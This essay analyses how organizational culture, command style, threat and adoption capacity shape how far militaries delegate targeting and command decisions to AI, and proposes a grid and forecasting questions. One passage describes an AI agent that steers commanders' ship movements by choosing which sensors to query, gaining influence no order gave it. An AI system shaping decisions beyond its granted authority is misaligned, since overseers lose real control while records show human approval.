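# Forecasting how far different militaries will delegate decisions to AI: the role of organizational culture

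## Background: military culture, command and AI

Armed forces with similar artificial intelligence (AI) may delegate very different decisions to it. Delegation here means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person would otherwise make. Suppose two militaries buy comparable software for picking out hostile drones on radar. One has an officer confirm each target before anyone fires. The other lets the software fire by itself at night, over open sea, or whenever more drones arrive than the crew can handle.

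Such a gap can have ordinary explanations. One military may face attacks that leave it less time to respond, have fewer trained operators, or answer to a government that forbids automatic fire. Culture may also explain part of the gap, through what officers learn to regard as normal, whom they trust and what gets them promoted. It is hard for a forecaster to tell how much culture adds after accounting for threat, money, technology and politics. Doing so requires some terms, most of which come from the study of command.

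### One decision, from sensor report to action

Command and control means how commanders direct their forces and keep track of what those forces are doing. The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander over the forces under him or her. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* distinguishes command, the exercise of authority, from control, the feedback that tells the commander what happened and allows adjustment. This distinction matters for AI because software can influence command without holding any authority, by shaping the information the commander receives.

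In one example, a radar at an air base detects a small object flying toward the runway and sends a sensor report with its position, speed and heading. The crew or a program then identifies the object by comparing its track with flight plans, radio signals and known types of drone, and labels it hostile with some degree of confidence. Next, a person or a program may recommend jamming the drone, firing an interceptor or waiting. An officer with the authority to fire approves, changes or refuses the recommendation. If the officer approves an interceptor, the launcher fires it, and the radar reports whether the object is still there.

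Soldiers often describe this sequence with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the U.S. Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to explain air combat. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* uses the loop to show what AI can do at each stage. In the observe stage, AI filters and combines more sensor data than people could read. In the orient stage, when people work out what the data mean, it highlights patterns and suggests what is likely to happen next. In the decide stage, it can simulate and compare courses of action, and in the act stage, an autonomous system can respond within milliseconds.

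Boyd regarded orientation as the central step, and the air base example shows why. If the screen shows "hostile, 97 percent" and the officer has eight seconds to respond, whoever or whatever produced that label has largely made the decision. Because the officer still has to approve, a military could truthfully report that a human authorizes every shot even if its software decides nearly every case.

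The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), which predates today's AI by decades but is still listed by the Corps as current, says that some kinds of control, such as guiding a missile in flight, happen so quickly and precisely that only computers can do them, while devising tactics and strategy takes experienced people. Nobody seriously disputes that machines may control some things, but militaries have to work out where the boundary lies now that software can do more of the identifying and recommending that used to need a person.

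Delegating a decision to a machine also only partly resembles delegating it to a lieutenant. In U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it, and subordinates are accountable to their commanders. Software cannot be accountable to anyone in that sense. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a court can convict and punish a commander who makes a wrong decision, but not a robot.

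### What counts as culture

Organizational culture is the set of shared beliefs, habits and rewards that shape how members of a military, or of one of its services, see problems and act. *Movement and Maneuver* (Zimmerman, Jackson and colleagues, 2019), a study of the American services by the research organization RAND, uses the work of organizational theorist Edgar Schein to explain how culture forms. In Schein's account, a group tries something that works, comes to treat it as the correct way, and teaches it to newcomers.

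Schein distinguished what an outsider can see (procedures, structures) from the reasons members give for it, and both from underlying assumptions that members may not know they hold. For example, an air-defence unit might routinely leave its launcher on automatic. Its officers might explain that automatic fire is faster, and the practice may rest on an underlying assumption that tired crews make worse mistakes than computers do. But headquarters could equally have ordered the setting, and the crews could dislike it. An outsider cannot tell which is true from the practice alone, and this is the standing problem with studying culture from outside. There is also no agreed instrument for measuring culture. Zimmerman and colleagues cite a 2009 review that examined 70 instruments for assessing organizational culture and found no single ideal one.

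The United States Navy and Air Force show how far two services of one country can differ. Zimmerman and colleagues find that naval officers still practise "command by negation", in which an officer tells a superior what he or she intends to do and goes ahead unless the superior objects. They trace the habit to the time before radio, when a captain at sea could not ask for instructions. The Air Force developed around the aeroplane and the pilot. Its traditional tenet was "centralized control, decentralized execution", and fighter pilots stand at the top of its internal hierarchy. It rejected unmanned aviation on cultural grounds for a number of years before deciding that drones were a boon. Both services answer to the same president and recruit from the same population, so nationality cannot explain the contrast.

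Zimmerman and colleagues based their account of service cultures on documents, workshops and interviews with 70 national security professionals. This is good evidence of how insiders describe their services, but weaker evidence of what they would do in combat. Such accounts can also become outdated. In 1989 the RAND analyst Carl Builder described the Navy as bound by tradition, but many of the experts whom Zimmerman and colleagues interviewed thought it no more so than the other services. The researchers could not tell whether Builder had been wrong or the Navy had changed. They also suspect that satellite communications, along with legal reform, have made naval officers more comfortable giving up some of their independence, which suggests that technology can change the culture a forecaster hopes to use to predict its uptake.

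Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with organizational culture.

Strategic culture means the beliefs about war and the use of force that a state's leaders and military share. It is broader than the culture of one organization. Jack Snyder's 1977 study of Soviet strategic culture, for instance, examined its implications for limited nuclear operations. Beliefs at that level might influence whether a government strikes first, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a radar crew checks its screen.

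Formal doctrine is the official written guidance on how to fight and command, and a headquarters can change it by rewriting it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine* reports that the new text replaces the old tenet with "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution". Habits change more slowly. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Townsend, head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, conceded that many soldiers found the official command philosophy "confusing or insincere" because what happened in their units differed from what the manual prescribed. Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had left junior leaders little room to lead. The Army began clarifying the manual, which addressed the confusion more than the insincerity.

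A usable claim about culture must name the organization and the habit it describes, and it must be falsifiable. A national stereotype instead assigns one trait to everyone of a nationality, as in the claim that an army will obey machines because its people are obedient. This ignores differences between services and doesn't explain how the trait would affect a decision in an operations room.

### Mission command and detailed command

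Much of the discussion of culture and military AI concerns how much superiors let subordinates decide. Under mission command, superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it, whereas under detailed command superiors prescribe the actions that subordinates carry out.

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik*. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only essential orders and leave tactical details to the officers on the spot, who could see the situation. Detailed command tries to remove this uncertainty by sending information up to a headquarters, which works out a plan and sends precise orders down. This allows close coordination, but it adapts slowly when the situation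 changes and works poorly when communications fail.

AI could support either centralized or decentralized command. It can show a distant general what every platoon is doing in real time, which may strongly tempt the general to interfere. It can also give a captain the kind of analysis that once required a large staff. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges the danger of micromanagement but suggests that Western militaries may be well placed to use AI to empower junior leaders, because they have a tradition of decentralized decisions. This argument rests on doctrine and history and still needs testing against what armies do in practice.

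The labels are also imprecise. NATO's definition of mission command combines centralized, clear intent with decentralized execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* objects that the term becomes empty if superiors delegate only execution, because subordinates carry out the orders under detailed command too. Mission command requires superiors to let subordinates choose the method.

Even an army committed to mission command varies how tightly it controls subordinates. U.S. Army doctrine calls for tighter control when several units must act in close sequence, as in an air assault or a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit. Commanders are also expected to weigh training, trust, risk and legal ambiguity. A forecaster who assigns a whole military one command style will miss this variation, which may be as large as the difference between two countries' militaries.

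### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

States are negotiating the definition of autonomous weapons. A United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible international instrument. In its *Rolling text* (2025), delegates provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In a working paper of August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states not to weaken or narrow the draft report's definition, which it treats as the foundation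 for every later provision (ICRC, 2026).

How many weapons count as autonomous depends partly on whether a person who tells a weapon to attack tanks has selected the target. In a session of the expert group transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained that a weapon still falls under the definition if people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to attack.

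*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two kinds of system by what they do, how they affect the decision to use force and how much of the targeting process they cover. The comparison is needed because both kinds can use the same software. A program that recognizes armoured vehicles in drone video supports a decision if an operator must press a button before the drone attacks. If the drone can attack without that approval, the same program is part of an autonomous weapon. A system whose operators press the button every time without looking is still legally described as decision support, but it works much like an autonomous weapon.

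### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means following a machine's output when it is wrong or needs more checking. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, define it more broadly as a human tendency to trust, accept and follow what computers produce. They worry that fluent language models will strengthen it, because users believe such models exercise careful judgement. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's output when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of robot taxis, which the public turns against as soon as one hits a child, even if they err far less often than human drivers.

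A forecaster cannot identify either error just from how often people accept a system's advice. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, 90 for real drones and 10 for harmless aircraft. One crew fires at all 100 and so attacks 10 harmless aircraft. Another crew rejects 30 alerts, 25 of them real and 5 false, so it attacks only 5 harmless aircraft but lets 25 drones through. The second crew makes three times as many mistakes, but a commander who dreads shooting down an airliner might still prefer it. To call either crew biased, a forecaster needs to know how often the system was right, what the crew could have checked in the time it had, and which mistake its superiors punish.

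### What militaries field, and why outsiders want a forecast

Militaries in 2026 use AI in weapons and, according to the ICRC, in decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Near the front, AI mostly recognizes targets and combines sensor data inside drones and fire-control systems. Higher headquarters use it to allocate forces and anticipate an enemy's movements, and at the top of the command it helps with intelligence analysis and long-range planning. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes decision-support systems as increasingly part of the stages before force is used, where they shape how planners design attacks and estimate harm to civilians. Erskine and Miller record that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made agreements in late 2024 to supply large language models for American defence and national security work through industry partners.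 In March 2026, ThePrint reported growing concern over AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

Outsiders can often find out that a military owns such a system, but it is harder to discover which decisions the military leaves to it, since that may depend on a software setting, a classified order or the habits of a night shift. Yet others need this information to plan. A government sending a drone toward a rival's coast would like to know whether an officer or a program will respond. Erskine and Miller point out that interactions between autonomous vehicles in the air or under water could escalate a confrontation that nobody intended. Allies who share a targeting network have reason to ask how carefully their partners check its output, and negotiators need some idea of which limits a military would accept and keep.

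Analysts have used culture to make related forecasts. Zimmerman and colleagues asked workshop participants how each service would react if the Pentagon focused only on China, or only on North Korea, for ten years. The researchers concluded, for example, that the Army would respond to a China-only policy by building its budget around other threats. They offered these judgements as signposts, not precise predictions. Their subject was competition for money and missions, where a general sense of each service's character helps a lot. A forecast about delegation has to be narrower, because the same military may let software steer an interceptor but not choose a target.

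## Stating the question: which decision, how much authority, by when

Nobody can forecast the answer to "Will this military trust AI?" because the question doesn't specify a decision or whether trust means a rule, a habit or an opinion. It also has no date, so a forecaster who answers yes can never be proved wrong.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which varied in lethality and in how much control people kept. Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Civilians' opinions are weak evidence of what officers will do, but a forecaster can borrow the survey's design and use one scale for the kind of decision and another for how much of it the machine makes.

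### The delegation grid

The grid below pairs five kinds of decision with four levels of AI authority. The entries are invented examples of each combination, and some of them may never exist.

| Decision | AI informs | AI recommends, a person approves each action | AI acts unless vetoed | AI acts within preset limits without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects | Displays a radar track with its speed and height | Suggests "hostile"; an operator confirms | Labels the track "hostile" unless an operator changes it | Labels tracks and passes them on unseen |
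| Choosing targets | Shows where hostile drones are | Proposes one drone; an officer approves | Fires after a countdown unless an officer stops it | Fires at any drone in a set area until dawn |
| Allocating forces | Lists which units are ready | Proposes moving a unit; the commander signs | Moves the unit in an hour unless the commander objects | Shifts patrol drones between sectors within a quota |
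| Planning operations | Estimates the fuel a plan needs | Drafts a plan; the commander approves | Sends out a revised plan unless headquarters objects | Changes routes and timings inside an approved plan |
| Going to war or using nuclear weapons | Estimates whether an attack has begun | Recommends a response; the leader decides | Starts retaliation unless the leader stops it | Retaliates if preset conditions hold |

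You can usually tell which level applies by asking what happens if the responsible person does nothing. If the action doesn't happen, the AI only recommends. If it goes ahead, the AI acts unless vetoed, much like a subordinate under the U.S. Navy's command by negation. But if nobody has the notice or the time to stop a particular action, the AI is acting without review.

In that last case, people still make a decision, but they make it earlier and for a whole class of situations. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) recommends a version of this, in which a commander sets a mission's limits and leaves parts of its execution to AI-enabled systems.

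Each decision needs its own code, and a forecaster should not add the codes into an overall autonomy score. A military that automates all its radar labelling and nothing else could get the same total as one that lets software recommend nuclear strikes. Codes can also change with the setting, since air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis can switch between modes.

### In, on and out of the loop

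Most public debate instead describes a human as in, on or out of the loop. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, takes its definitions of these terms from the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. With a human in the loop, the system stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts under supervision and the human can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe and correct it in time. These terms match the grid's three higher levels of authority.

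*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that people use "human in the loop" both for a person who decides with AI assistance and for an AI that decides while a person occasionally steps in. A defence ministry that promises to keep a human in the loop could mean either arrangement.

The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is also blurred. *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference as one of degree, citing the U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. Both may allow human control, although no human can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine. A forecasting question therefore has to state how many seconds an operator must have for a veto to count. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the loop metaphor, which comes from robotics, where signals run in a circle between sensor, controller and motor. Software that produces a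 decision has no return path unless someone builds one.

Official definitions are more useful here. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. This agrees with the position of the UN expert group's chair.

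Even this wording leaves hard cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, or whether that would count as choosing its own targets.

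### Formal authority and actual reliance

Each decision needs two codes, one for formal authority (who is entitled to decide under law, policy or doctrine) and one for actual reliance (how far people follow the system's output without checking it). Knowing what the technology can do isn't enough to assign either code. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

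An officer can have formal authority over every target and still rely on the system's recommendation for most of them. Suppose one officer must approve every target that a system recommends, and the system recommends 120 an hour. That leaves 30 seconds for each. If a real check (studying the image, finding a second source and consulting the list of protected sites) takes three minutes, the officer can check only 20 targets an hour, or one in six. Checking all of them would take six officers doing nothing else. In general, if *n* officers each need *t* minutes per check and the system makes *r* recommendations an hour, the largest share they can check is 60*n*/(*rt*), up to a maximum of 1.

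Suppose 5 percent of the recommendations, or six an hour, are wrong. An officer who checks 20 at random and spots every error among them will catch one of the six on average and approve the other five. The officer would catch more errors if the system flagged its doubtful cases. Either way, the records will list a human approval for every strike.

Requiring a minimum time for each decision helps only a little. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for defensive systems that cannot wait. It argues, from research that includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. But an officer who spent five seconds on each recommendation could still approve 720 an hour. ARI accepts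 that time is not enough without training, good interfaces and a command culture that expects operators to question the machine. Organizational culture could matter here, because two headquarters with the same software and workload might treat an officer who slows things down very differently.

Richard, Frase and colleagues point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that operators approve more of a system's recommendations when it becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes routine. They recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations, and why. Exercise planners could also plant recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the staff catch.

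Outsiders rarely see such records, but they may be able to find out how a system is designed. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists four properties that preserve human authority:

- Staff can reject an output without disrupting their work.
- They can see which model, data and rules produced it.
- Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a more senior level.
- No output can directly trigger the use of force.

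A contract or manual that describes these features is evidence that review is possible, but it doesn't establish whether anyone reviews anything when they are busy.

### Influence without a transfer of authority

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and information. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to use such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. On the grid, Agent Network looks like a system that informs or recommends.

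Richard and colleagues argue that agents of this kind gain decision rights anyway, because choosing which sources to consult determines what information the commander can reason from. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map for a group of warships. It combines radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports, and requests more data wherever it finds a gap.

Suppose two faint contacts appear, one to the north and one to the south. The agent rates the northern contact as more uncertain and queries an aircraft near it. The map soon shows a detailed threat in the north and a vague mark in the south, so the officers send their ships north. The agent's choice of what to examine strongly influenced that decision, even though the officers made it themselves and no order gave the agent any say over where ships go. When the watch changes, the new officers inherit the agent's inferences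 and observations without being able to tell them apart.

Richard and colleagues mostly inferred these effects from how agents work and did not test them in the field, so their size is unknown. A forecaster can still allow for them by treating the choice of sources as part of identifying objects.

### Coding two systems

In one hypothetical system, a coastal battery labels radar tracks by itself and fires at drones over a marked stretch of sea unless an officer stops it within ten seconds. Its officers watch closely and stop it when a friendly helicopter strays into the area. In a second hypothetical system, an agent at a fleet headquarters maintains the shared map and proposes where ships should go, and the commander must approve each move. But in an exercise, the staff approved 98 of 100 proposals, typically within eight seconds, and missed most of the faulty ones that the umpires had planted.

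| Decision | Battery: formal authority | Battery: actual reliance | Fleet agent: formal authority | Fleet agent: actual reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects | Acts without review | Acts without review | Informs | Acts without review, since it picks its own sources |
| Choosing targets | Acts unless vetoed | Acts unless vetoed | Not used | Not used |
| Allocating forces | Not used | Not used | Recommends | Close to acting unless vetoed |

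Neither system is involved in planning operations or in decisions about war and nuclear weapons. The battery would attract more public attention, because under the Department of Defense directive it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The fleet agent is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it, although its staff have drifted further from the rules than the battery crew have.

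"Allocating forces" is a broad heading, so a forecasting question has to specify which kind of move it covers. Richard and colleagues compare two proposals that look alike to a tester who sorts them by type. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins.

### From a cell to a question

The battery's cell for choosing targets could become a question about another navy: *By 31 December 2028, will the navy of Country X have fielded a system that fires at uncrewed aircraft without an operator approving each attack?* The question needs some rules before anyone assigns it a probability.

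- "Fielded" means in operational use, as in the U.S. directive. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count.
- An operator approves an attack only by selecting an individual drone or a particular group of drones. Permission to fire at anything in an area does not count as approval.
- The question applies only if the navy owns a system capable of such fire by 1 January 2028 and is not then at war. Otherwise it is void.
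- A yes requires a published order or manual, an official statement, an audit or accident report, or reports from two news organizations with separate sources. A manufacturer's brochure is not enough.
- If no such evidence has appeared by 30 June 2029, the answer is no.

The ownership and peacetime conditions matter most for studying culture. If a forecaster asks the same question about two navies that both own a capable system and are at peace, a difference between the forecasts can't come from one navy lacking the equipment or already fighting. Law, politics and the level of threat could still explain the difference.

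This question covers formal authority and how crews set up the system, but not how carefully they watch it. A companion question about reliance might be whether a published audit will show operators rejecting fewer than one recommendation in 50. Such audits are rare, so forecasts of reliance will usually be less certain and harder to score.

### Secrecy, vague terms and purchases

Bareis and Bächle note in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that states classify most development of these weapons but also advertise their AI capabilities to deter enemies. A forecaster may therefore underestimate or overestimate how much a military has delegated. The sample question defaults to no, so a yes requires delegation that becomes publicly known. A forecaster who thinks the navy has a 60 percent chance of delegating, and that evidence would emerge in half of those cases, should answer 30 percent.

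Vague terms can leave a question unresolved even when the facts are public. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. The question of whether anyone used "autonomous weapons" in Libya would have no agreed answer without a definition of the term.

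Official phrases don't solve the problem. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that ambiguity suits those who deploy the systems. Definitions also change. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a House defence bill also called for one. A question should therefore state its definition in full, because "autonomous under Pentagon policy" may mean something else by the closing date.

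Purchases are also easy to mistake for delegation. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts at least $75 billion allocated to American military AI programs since 2016, excluding secret ones. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command already uses Maven, a digital map and mission-control system. That is good evidence that American commanders have the software, but it doesn't show how many of its suggestions their staffs check.

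## Choosing the predictors: what theories of military innovation imply

A forecaster judging whether Country X's navy is likely to let a system fire at drones without approval will find most of the candidate reasons for either answer in military innovation studies, the study of why armed forces change how they fight. Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017) builds on a 2006 survey by Adam Grissom, who sorted the field's explanations into civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture.

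These theories are based mostly on studies of older changes, such as tanks and bombers, so using them to make predictions about AI takes some inference. The evidence also comes mostly from Western militaries, which, as Griffin notes, gave researchers unusual access during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Much less evidence comes from closed militaries, the ones outsiders most need to forecast.

### Threat and civilian intervention

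Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared two explanations of how France, Britain and Germany prepared for war between the world wars. According to organization theory, a military left to itself adopts whatever doctrine brings it money, independence, prestige and predictability, usually an offensive one. According to balance-of-power theory, civilian leaders step in when enemies grow stronger and make the military prepare for the war it is likely to face. Posen found balance-of-power theory more useful. In his account, civilians succeed with the help of "mavericks", unconventional officers who supply the military knowledge ministers lack.

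Applied to AI, this theory predicts that militaries will delegate more after threats increase, and that ministers will push for this harder than officers will. Delegation should increase first where the threat leaves the least time to respond, as in missile defence. When threats are low, the theory predicts that officers will automate work they don't mind losing and keep the decisions that give them status.

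Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes a similar prediction about nuclear forces. States that doubt whether their weapons would survive an enemy's first strike should be more tempted to automate, because they fear losing the chance to retaliate. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. He leaves the question open until there is more evidence.

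Threat is hard to use as a predictor because it can justify opposite choices. *Culture and French Military Doctrine Before World War II* (Kier 1996) shows this for France, which knew throughout the interwar period that Germany had more people and industry. French planners concluded from this weakness in the 1920s that they had to attack and win quickly, before Germany's advantages took effect, and in the 1930s that they had to defend and wait for allies. A threatened navy could likewise automate its guns because it has so little time to react, or keep officers in charge because it can't risk shooting down an ally's aircraft.

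Civilian pressure can also backfire. In 1936 Charles de Gaulle asked the parliamentarian Paul Reynaud to support his plan for an offensive armoured force. His fellow officers were scandalized that he had gone to a politician, and the next year the High Command dropped him from the promotion list. A minister who champions an AI program may therefore slow it in a military that resents civilian interference.

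### Promotion and service politics

Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) looks for the source of change inside the services. Each service contains branches with different ideas about how to win, and a major innovation happens when one group wins that argument with what Rosen calls "a new theory of victory". According to Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), Rosen's view is that reformers also need steady support from senior leaders and long-term career paths, so the process often takes decades and happens mainly in peacetime.

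A forecaster who accepts this should look at promotion lists before AI strategies. If officers who run automated air-defence or drone units regularly become generals, their service is likely to delegate more, because its leaders will have built their careers on automated systems. If pilots hold nearly all the senior posts, the service is likely to automate support work sooner than air combat.

An officer usually needs about 25 years to become a general or admiral, so a career track that a service creates in 2026 will produce few senior champions before about 2050. Only existing career tracks can matter much for a forecasting question that closes in 2028.

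Rosen expected war to produce adaptation more often than lasting innovation, because commanders under pressure have little room to rebuild an organization. Some later research supports this. Griffin describes Nina Kollars's study of soldiers who improvised their own gun trucks, whose informal networks solved the immediate problem without necessarily changing the army. Sergio Catignani found that good improvisation in the field can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. A unit's decision to let its drones choose targets in wartime may therefore be weak evidence of what its army will permit five years later.

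### Culture as a filter

Kier accepts that civilians constrain militaries but argues that culture determines how officers respond. Her main evidence is the French army's change from an offensive to a defensive doctrine in 1929. Politicians had shortened conscripts' service for domestic reasons, and French officers believed that short-term conscripts could not carry out an attack. The officers therefore adopted a defensive doctrine, although another army might have trained the same conscripts to attack.

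Her case against the threat explanation rests partly on timing, since French war plans became defensive four years before Hitler took power, when Germany had hardly any army. She also notes that officers at the time repeatedly linked the change to conscription, not to German strength.

She also disputes that militaries simply pursue their own interests. French airmen fought hard for an independent air force but gave only half-hearted support to strategic bombing, the doctrine that would have strengthened their case. Britain's Royal Air Force won its independence fairly easily and stayed committed to bombing long afterwards. If both services had cared only about independence, the French should have supported bombing more strongly than the British.

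*Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* (Porch, 2000) reviews Kier's *Imagining war*, the book that grew out of this research. Porch objects that France and Britain lost because they executed their doctrines badly, not because the doctrines were wrong. This weakens culture as an explanation of the defeat, but it weakens Kier's account of where the French doctrine came from much less, and that account is the part a forecaster would use.

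For AI, the theory predicts that two militaries under the same rule may follow it very differently. Suppose two governments require an officer to approve every strike. One military regards approval as skilled work, assigns experienced officers to it and accepts the delay. The other regards it as paperwork and gives it to whoever is free. Officers have the same formal authority in both, but the second military relies more on the AI. Culture should therefore predict reliance better than it predicts formal authority, which civilians often set, although reliance is much harder to observe.

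Griffin reports that cultural approaches now largely dominate the study of military innovation. Dima Adamsky's comparison of Russia, the United States and Israel is among the best-known examples. Griffin attributes this dominance partly to timing, because militaries struggling in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted to understand their own cultures and gave access to scholars who studied military culture. The popularity of cultural explanations is therefore weak evidence that culture matters more than threat or money.

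### Adoption capacity

Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* proposes adoption-capacity theory, which holds that a military will adopt an innovation if it has the money and can manage the organizational change. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, which is why few navies operate them well. Organizations find change easier if they already spend on experiments, define their main task broadly and have not had many decades to build up internal groups that can block change.

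AI shifts the balance between the financial and organizational barriers to adoption. A military can buy or adapt much of the software commercially, so a lack of money should exclude fewer countries than it did with carriers, but reorganizing a headquarters around the software remains difficult. In his 2026 article, Horowitz writes that leadership in the technology is "less than half the battle", and that the states that gain most are generally those that develop the strategy and doctrine to use it.

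Adoption capacity is a better predictor of which militaries could delegate decisions to AI than of which will choose to. A rich and flexible military might use its resources to check AI systems more thoroughly, with more analysts and better test ranges. A poorer one might delegate more because it has nobody to do the checking. The theory is most useful for identifying militaries that are unlikely to delegate. If a navy cannot keep its radars working, a forecaster can put a low probability on it letting its weapons fire automatically, without knowing anything about its culture.

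Experience with a technology also matters. Horowitz proposes a conceptual model in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though reliable breech-loaders and repeaters were available. Two militaries with the same culture could delegate differently because one had its first serious accident last year. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the early hype.

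### The command-style argument

None of these theories settles how trust between people affects trust in machines, and two popular arguments make opposite predictions. The command-style argument has four steps:

1. Officers trained in mission command are used to letting subordinates act without asking permission.
2. That habit makes them comfortable with unsupervised action in general, not only with people they have trained.
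3. An AI system can earn trust as a subordinate does, by performing an assigned task well.
4. These officers will therefore let machines act within preset limits sooner than officers who expect to approve every action.

Doctrine gives some support to the idea that machines can earn trust. Australian doctrine, the example used in *Meaningful Human Command*, bases mutual trust on confidence and ties it to competence at the assigned task. A program that has correctly identified 10,000 radar tracks has shown competence at that task. But mission command also expects a subordinate to understand the purpose of an order and act on that purpose when circumstances change. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, several principles shared by Western doctrines apply to machines only in part, depending on the machine's capabilities and role.

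The weakest step is the one from trusting people to accepting unsupervised machines. Horowitz cites survey research from almost a decade ago in which soldiers on the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones for air strikes supporting their own unit, even if both had identical capabilities, apparently because they valued having a pilot overhead. That preference may fade as drones become ordinary, and we can't tell from such a survey whether soldiers from a more rigid army would have answered differently.

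Mission command may even make officers resist delegating decisions to AI. In a military that rewards judgement and initiative, a machine that exercises judgement threatens to take over the work that earns officers respect. Horowitz observes that the United States, Britain and Israel regularly describe trained professionals as the key to their success, despite all their technology. Mission command also lets officers choose how to carry out a mission, so they may choose to leave the software switched off.

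So mission command might make units differ more in how much they delegate to AI, without changing the average. An army that practises detailed command could delegate more uniformly, because every battery complies when headquarters orders the use of automatic mode. A forecaster who compares only national averages would miss this difference.

### The substitution argument

The substitution argument starts from distrust:

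1. A ruler fears that officers will disobey orders or stage a coup.
2. Machines have no ambitions or political loyalties.
3. The ruler, or a few loyal people, can control the machines.
4. The ruler will therefore replace officers' judgement with machines where disobedience would be most dangerous.

In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Horowitz asked whether autocracies would be especially drawn to such weapons. He explains the reasoning more fully in his 2026 article. Rulers who fear coups often promote officers for loyalty over skill, which weakens their forces. They also have to arm units, such as fighter squadrons, that could turn on them. With robotic units, loyalists could run a larger force from a central post the regime controls. In nuclear forces, automation would reduce the number of people between the ruler and a launch.

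Heather Roff made a similar argument about repression on the Duck of Minerva blog in March 2016. A dictator has to pay the police and soldiers who keep the population down and keep them content, which would be unnecessary with autonomous weapons. A reader suggested a less futuristic version in which many unarmed operators control riot robots remotely from a few buildings, while a few armed loyalists watch the operators. This would give the regime most of the benefit with very little machine autonomy, so a ruler who distrusts his forces may choose remote control instead of delegating decisions to AI.

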